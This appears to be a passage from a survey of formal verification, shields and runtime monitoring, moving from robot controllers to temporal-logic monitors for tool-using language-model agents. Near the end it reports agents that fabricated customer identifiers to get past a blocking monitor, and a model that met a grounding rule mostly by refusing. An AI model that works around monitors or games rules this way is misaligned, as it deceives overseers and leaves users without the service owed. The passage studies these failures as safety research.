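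The regions can be very small. One benchmark in the competition uses indoor pictures from a camera that moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a robot travelling at one metre per second covers in ten microseconds. The winner settled 99 of the 100 problems, but a proof about a journey across a room would need to link an enormous number of such regions.

Some researchers define the pictures with a neural network that generates them. In another benchmark, this generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance from the camera. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two networks as one with five inputs, and checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. Of 21 such properties, α,β-CROWN proved eight, found counterexamples to twelve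 and left one undecided.

A trained image generator probably gives the closest available definition of "a vehicle ten metres away" in pixels, and it lets a verifier cover a range of distances at once. But the definition includes only images the generator can produce. If its training images contained no low sun, the proof is unlikely to cover glare.

### Proofs about the control loop

Whether a system meets a goal over time depends on its whole control loop, in which it senses its surroundings, acts, changes its situation and senses again. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a fault that checking each part separately would not have revealed. A driverless car had a planner that chose its path, a safety system that braked hard if the car strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a controller that limited how quickly the car could steer at low speed. As the car pulled away into a tight turn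 beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made it run wide, towards the barrier. The safety system then braked, which lowered the speed and tightened the steering limit further. The car could be left stuttering in the middle of the junction.

A proof about the loop can reveal dangers that a proof about the network alone misses. Suppose that a robot is d metres from the edge of the lava, and wind may push it up to 0.1 metres closer at each step. A network moves the robot towards the lava by 0.5 × ReLU(d − 0.4). A verifier can prove that the network never moves the robot closer when it is within 0.4 metres. But the network doesn't move the robot away either, so four gusts of 0.1 metres can push it from 0.4 metres into the lava.

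If a second unit backs the robot away by 0.5 × ReLU(0.4 − d), where d is its current distance from the lava in metres, its next distance is at least 0.5d + 0.1. If d is at least 0.2, the next distance is also at least 0.2, so a robot that starts at least 0.2 metres away stays at least that far away forever. The condition "d is at least 0.2" is an inductive invariant. It reduces a claim about every future step to a claim about one step, which a neural-network verifier can check.

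The proof also shows how accurate the camera has to be. If the camera may overestimate the distance by up to 0.1 metres, the guaranteed margin shrinks from 0.2 metres to 0.1, and if by up to 0.2 metres, no margin is left. The engineers now have a definite requirement for the camera, but to prove that the camera meets it, they would need a definition of every picture it might take.

The 2026 competition included 12 problems of this kind. Each combined a controller, a model of the system it controls and a learned safety certificate into one network. The verifier had to check, for every state in a bounded space, that the certificate admits only safe states and that the system never leaves the admitted states. Three tools settled all 12 problems, proving six properties and refuting six. The networks had between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and the systems had two to six state variables.

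Other proofs address liveness. A controller is stable if the system settles towards its target. Researchers can prove this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system reaches the target. One benchmark checks such a function for a simulated drone. Only two tools solved all 80 problems, and the next best solved nine. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a small neural network that approximates the usual equations, so the proofs apply to that approximation. These results are much stronger than local robustness, but they concern far smaller networks, none of which had to interpret a camera image.

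### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems. A system would need a world model, which describes mathematically how its actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model. In the wind example, the world model is the rule for the robot's next distance, the specification is "never touch lava", and the evidence is the invariant.

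One argument for the proposal is that testers can only try situations they think of, and a capable system may behave differently in others. A proof covers every situation in the world model, including those nobody thought to test. It also does not require anyone to trust or understand the AI. A system whose motives are unknown could search for a controller and a proof, and a small, well-understood program could check the result. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's current plan for a British research programme, relies on this difference between searching and checking. Ammann also cites a precedent from ordinary software, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew.

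A serious objection is that nobody has an adequate world model. A proof about helicopter software can rely on the processor's published design, but there is no such specification for the children, pets and wet floors that a household robot deals with. If a proof puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, the proof cannot justify an overall figure much below 1 per cent. Work on lowering the one-in-a-million figure would be wasted until somebody improved the model.

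Ammann replies that the model should include the uncertainty, using ranges of probabilities as well as single values. A model might, for example, have the robot slip between 1 and 5 per cent of the time, and the proof would then have to hold for every rate in that range. Ranges work well for known quantities that people cannot measure exactly, but they do not help with a puddle that nobody included in the model. Her plan also has the system compare its observations with the model while it runs, which could reveal the puddle, though perhaps only after the robot has entered it.

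The other main objection is that nobody can specify harm. The charging robot needs only three rules because people know what can go wrong on its floor. A general-purpose assistant could cause harm through advice, persuasion or software, and no list of atomic propositions covers all of these. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. Harms that would have occurred anyway then don't count against the system, but somebody still has to define "harmful". The meaning of "doing nothing" can also be unclear. For a car at motorway speed, it could mean holding the wheel still or braking to a stop.

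Supporters can make both objections much weaker by choosing narrower tasks. Ammann's examples include balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have detailed models and broadly agree that blackouts are bad. The objections remain strong against a guarantee for a general assistant, the kind of system that prompted the proposal. Even for narrower systems, Ammann treats the choice of acceptable risk as an open problem, because the people affected may disagree about it. She also notes that a regulator would need good reason to believe that a company's proof is about the system it actually sells.

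### ARIA's change of direction

The programme behind Ammann's plan belongs to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple previously led it. It began in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

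ARIA has since dropped much of that plan, cancelling the machine learning part of the programme and moving £18 million from it to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive without a dedicated team. Ammann also gives the political reason that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA stopped before choosing a team for that phase, so the cancellation is not evidence that the gatekeeper would have failed.

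The programme is due to end in late 2027 and now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of widely used software and hardware, including software that contains AI agents. It is also taking applications for a few more projects in quarterly rounds, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026. Most of this work would prove properties of code that an AI system writes or runs inside. This is more achievable than proving properties of the AI system's own behaviour, because code has an exact meaning and its specification does not have to define real-world objects such as pedestrians. Controllers for physical systems are still planned, but Ammann puts them later, once the tools have matured.

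## Monitoring and correcting behaviour while the system runs

Engineers who cannot prove in advance that a neural network will meet its goal can still check its behaviour as it runs. A monitor is a program that reads a trace one observation at a time and reports whether the specification is satisfied, violated or still undecided. It needs the specification and the labels, but no model of the policy, because it checks only the steps the policy took. Monitoring the charging robot therefore takes the same few table look-ups per step whether its policy is three lines of code or a network with a billion parameters. Unlike a proof, which covers every run of a model, each verdict covers only one run.

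### Three verdicts

*Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) gives the usual definition of a monitor's verdict on an unfinished run. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" never changes once the monitor reaches it.

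The robot's five-state automaton becomes a monitor when each state has a verdict. No continuation from "failed" can meet the goal, so its verdict is "violated". From any of the other four states, the robot could still dry off, charge and behave well forever, or it could drive into lava, so their verdict is "undecided". Minimising the monitor then merges the two dry states and the two wet ones, which leaves only "dry", "wet" and "failed". The monitor no longer records whether the robot has charged, because that fact cannot change the verdict on the whole goal. An auditor who wants to know it should monitor the three clauses separately:

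| Clause | Event that settles it | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never touch lava | Touching lava | Violated |
| Eventually charge | Charging | Satisfied |
| Dry off before charging | Charging while wet | Violated |

A finite trace cannot confirm "never touch lava" or refute "eventually charge", because the robot might still do either later. If the robot has done neither after a year, both clauses are still undecided. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a version of monitoring with four verdicts, which distinguishes the two cases by calling "never touch lava" presumably true and "eventually charge" presumably false.

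A monitor is useless for a goal such as "keep returning to the charger forever", because no finite trace can show whether the system satisfies or violates it. To make the goal monitorable, the designer would have to add a deadline, such as a charge at least every 500 steps.

*Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) explains that a program can monitor an arbitrary LTL formula by building one Büchi automaton for the formula and another for its negation. The formula is violated once the first automaton can no longer accept, and satisfied once the second can no longer accept. According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), the resulting monitor can be doubly exponential in size.

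*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that monitors should keep LTL's infinite-trace meaning because they observe only the beginning of a longer run. That meaning suits a robot that works for years, but a software agent's session ends, so the finite-trace meaning fits it better.

### Shields

A monitor may report lava only after the robot has entered it, which is too late to protect the robot. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that would lead to a violation. Designers compute the shield from a model of the world by solving a game against the environment, like the one for the flooding floor.

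Suppose four tiles slope down to lava. Tile 1 is ordinary floor, tiles 2 and 3 are ice, and tile 4 is lava. On ice, the robot slides down one tile at each step, whatever it tries to do. The shield comes from this calculation:

1. Mark tile 4 as lost.
2. Mark every tile where each available action could lead to a lost tile. Tile 3 is now lost.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. Tile 2 is lost next, but tile 1 is not, because the robot can stay there.
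4. On the remaining tiles, allow only actions that cannot lead to a lost tile.

The shield therefore blocks the move from tile 1 to tile 2, although tile 2 is harmless in itself. A simpler filter that blocked only moves straight into lava would let the robot onto the ice, and by tile 3 the robot would have no safe action left.

For the water rule, the designer runs the same calculation on each pair of tile and monitor state. The shield then lets a dry robot next to a charger move forward but stops a wet one.

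Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe two places to put a shield. It can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the action the policy chooses and correct it only if it would cause a violation. Either arrangement can protect the robot during and after training.

According to *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy and shield together never violate the specification. As with model checking, this guarantee holds only if the model includes everything that can happen in the real world, though it can leave out how the network works and how likely each event is. The shield also needs correct labels.

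Ignoring probabilities makes a shield cautious. If a draught might push the robot from tile 1 onto the ice, even once in a million steps, the shield keeps the robot off tile 1. If draughts everywhere in the room might push the robot further than it can drive back, no tile is safe and no shield exists. A shield that enforces only safety rules doesn't make the robot do its job.

Computing a shield is harder when the robot cannot determine its exact position. The designer must then consider sets of tiles that the robot might be on, and 64 tiles have about 18 billion billion such sets. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* notes that the underlying problem takes exponential time in the worst case, though methods based on satisfiability solvers scale well in practice.

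Looking only a limited number of steps ahead takes less computation. In 2021, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues tried this on Atari video games. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that the best available trained agents violated most of them. Their shield used the game emulator to explore the next few steps, and it made the agents safer overall. The emulator is an exact model of the game, but a car or household robot has no exact model of its surroundings. Limited look-ahead can also miss dangers that are more steps away than the shield checks. On the icy slope, the robot reaches lava three moves after it leaves tile 1, so a shield that looked only two moves ahead would let it leave.

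### Temporal rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that issues refunds. Companies already have written procedures for much of this work, and researchers now turn them into temporal rules over tool calls. For example, "Get approval before issuing a refund" becomes ¬refund W approval. Labelling is easier here than for a robot that relies on a camera, because the software records the name and arguments of every call, such as the amount of a refund. The meaning of an email is still hard to label.

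In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for LLM agents. Thirteen of the studies used temporal logic. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches. They also graded the evidence for nine of the field's main claims and gave seven the lowest rating, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting.

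One of those claims is that blocking bad actions may not produce good results. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) tested two fairly small models on simulated airline and retail tasks. Dantas and colleagues report that the monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents often made up customer identifiers and tried another. No independent study has repeated the result. The survey also describes Agent-C, which generates a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's task completion rate from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent, so the effect of blocking on task completion probably depends on what the agent can do after a block.

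Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, compared different responses to a rule violation. In their language, a rule such as G(search → F cite) means that the agent must eventually cite a source after every search. Rules can also refer to each item in a trace, such as every file the agent opened. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the satisfied rules' share of the total weight. Before a tool call runs, the program adds the call to the trace so far and checks whether it definitely breaks a rule. The program can only check rules about what must eventually happen once the run ends.

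The experiment covered seven models and 12 kinds of workflow, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tasks needed between 2 and 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. In the "block and warn" setting, the program blocked a forbidden call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. In the "soft block" setting, the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance scores.

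| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Averaged over the models, warnings raised compliance from 0.76 to 0.85, while compliance under the stricter setting was 0.75. Ending a run removes the agent's chance to recover from mistakes. But warnings slightly lowered the scores of the two models that had complied best without them, and Elkoussy and Perez have no general explanation of when enforcement helps.

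Most failures involved the order of calls, which temporal rules describe well. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 95 per cent of the checks on how often it called each tool, but only 15 per cent of those on the overall sequence. It still gave the right answer 94 per cent of the time, so testing only its answers would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Elkoussy and Perez used the same score as a training reward for a small, four-billion-parameter model, together with rewards for correct answers and for following the reference sequence of tool calls. On 39 tasks with unfamiliar patterns, the model's compliance rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its share of correct answers from 8 to 46 per cent. They trained only one model, and the arithmetic tools never failed or returned ambiguous results, so the gains may be smaller in a real office.

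### Supervision by contract

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, which expresses each rule as a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. A contract might assume that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisations, and guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. The assumption and the guarantee each become an automaton over tool calls. If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent rejects the call before it runs and tells the agent which rule it would have broken. Where possible, it also suggests what to do next, such as checking the policy first.

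Xiao and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. In the table below, "success" means completing a task that the procedure permits, and "safety" means blocking one that it forbids.

| Method | Success (per cent) | Safety (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91 | 32 |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64 | 94 |
| Second language model checks each call | 24 | 98 |
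| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45 per cent when the procedure was put in the instructions, but stayed at 98 per cent under ContrAgent, whose contracts were unchanged. This is an advantage for a regulator, who could approve one set of rules and keep it when the company changes models.

ContrAgent measured success and safety on separate groups of tasks, whereas *The Verifier Tax* required the agent to be both safe and correct on the same task, so the results are not directly comparable, although ContrAgent's look far better. ContrAgent's contracts also had few gaps because they came from the procedures that the benchmark uses to decide what is allowed. Two of ContrAgent's three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, whose software they adapted.

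ContrAgent blocks a call that breaks a rule, but a call can also leave the agent with no permitted way to finish. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a shield. It turns a manual into a game between the agent and its tools, and blocks any call after which the agent might be unable to finish without breaking a rule. In the paper's example, an agent booking a business trip must check the distance before it books anything, and must not book a flight of less than 500 kilometres. The shield also stops the agent from ending the session before it has made a booking. This turns "eventually book" into the safety rule "never stop before booking", which a shield can enforce. But a language model translates the task and some of the tools' replies into atomic propositions, so a mislabelled reply can still lead to a wrong decision.

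### Harm that the rules do not catch

A monitor can detect a harm only if its atomic propositions describe that harm. The refund contract, for example, would not stop an agent from insulting a customer. When Xiao and colleagues ran ContrAgent on 571 recorded conversations, it found 87 per cent of the unsafe ones, and those it missed were unsafe because of what the text meant. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives temporal rules from the written instructions that come with agents' tools. In a test on 152 runs, the rules caught 95.8 per cent of violations, and about one alarm in ten was false. The monitor observes only tool calls, so it cannot check what happens inside a script that an agent runs.

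Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that a monitor's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the logic can express. For example, if the trace never records approvals, a rule that every deletion needs earlier approval raises an alarm at every deletion.

A monitor may also raise the alarm too late. Kekatos and colleagues replayed 1,931 recorded runs that had ended in a harmful action. Their rules gave a warning before that action in 52 per cent of the runs, only at the action itself in 18 per cent, and never in 30 per cent. A warning at the action is soon enough if the monitor checks each call before the call runs, but not if somebody reads the log afterwards. The rules also raised an alarm on 29 per cent of harmless runs, which would be too many for automatic blocking.

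Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction may leave an inconsistent state. If an agent has cancelled a customer's old flight and the monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight at all. Someone has to decide for each rule whether the monitor should block the action, undo earlier steps or call a person.

An agent can also obey a rule without doing what the rule's author wanted. Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule requiring every name or number in an answer to appear in something the agent had looked up. A refusal contains no names or numbers, so it satisfies the rule. When they told the model Gemma-4-31B to rely only on what it had found, the share of its answers that satisfied the rule rose from 1.6 to 13.1 per cent. But only 3.4 per cent of its answers both satisfied the rule and were correct, and most of the extra compliant answers were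 refusals.

Conversely, a monitor can report breaches that hardly matter. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service runs in which the model Claude 3.7 had reached the right outcome. In 97 to 99 per cent of them, it had broken a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A regulator who saw only the number of violations might think that almost every customer had received poor service.

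### What a log gives an auditor

A proof is about a model of the system, whereas a monitor's log is evidence about the deployed product in use, so a single log entry can show that the model is wrong.

A log can also show how often the assumptions held. ContrAgent records whether a contract's assumption or its guarantee failed, which helps an auditor decide whether to investigate the agent or its surroundings. If a robot's guarantee assumes a dry floor, the log might show that the floor flooded on 40 days in a year. The guarantee would not have applied on those days.

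How often the shield intervenes also shows how much a robot depends on it. Two robots might each work for a month without touching lava, even though the shield stopped one twice and the other 400 times. The second robot depends far more on the shield and the model behind it, but a proof about the shielded system would give the same result for both.

Such a log is most useful if it gives a reason for each intervention. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) requires every refusal to name the rule it is based on and the evidence for it, because the person who accepts or overrides the refusal becomes responsible for the result. In the paper's simulated missions, the agent recovered and finished within the rules after about four in five refusals. An auditor could check these records for rules that people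 often override, since those rules may be badly written.

The log inherits any mistakes in the labels, so the auditor should ask for the camera's pictures as well.
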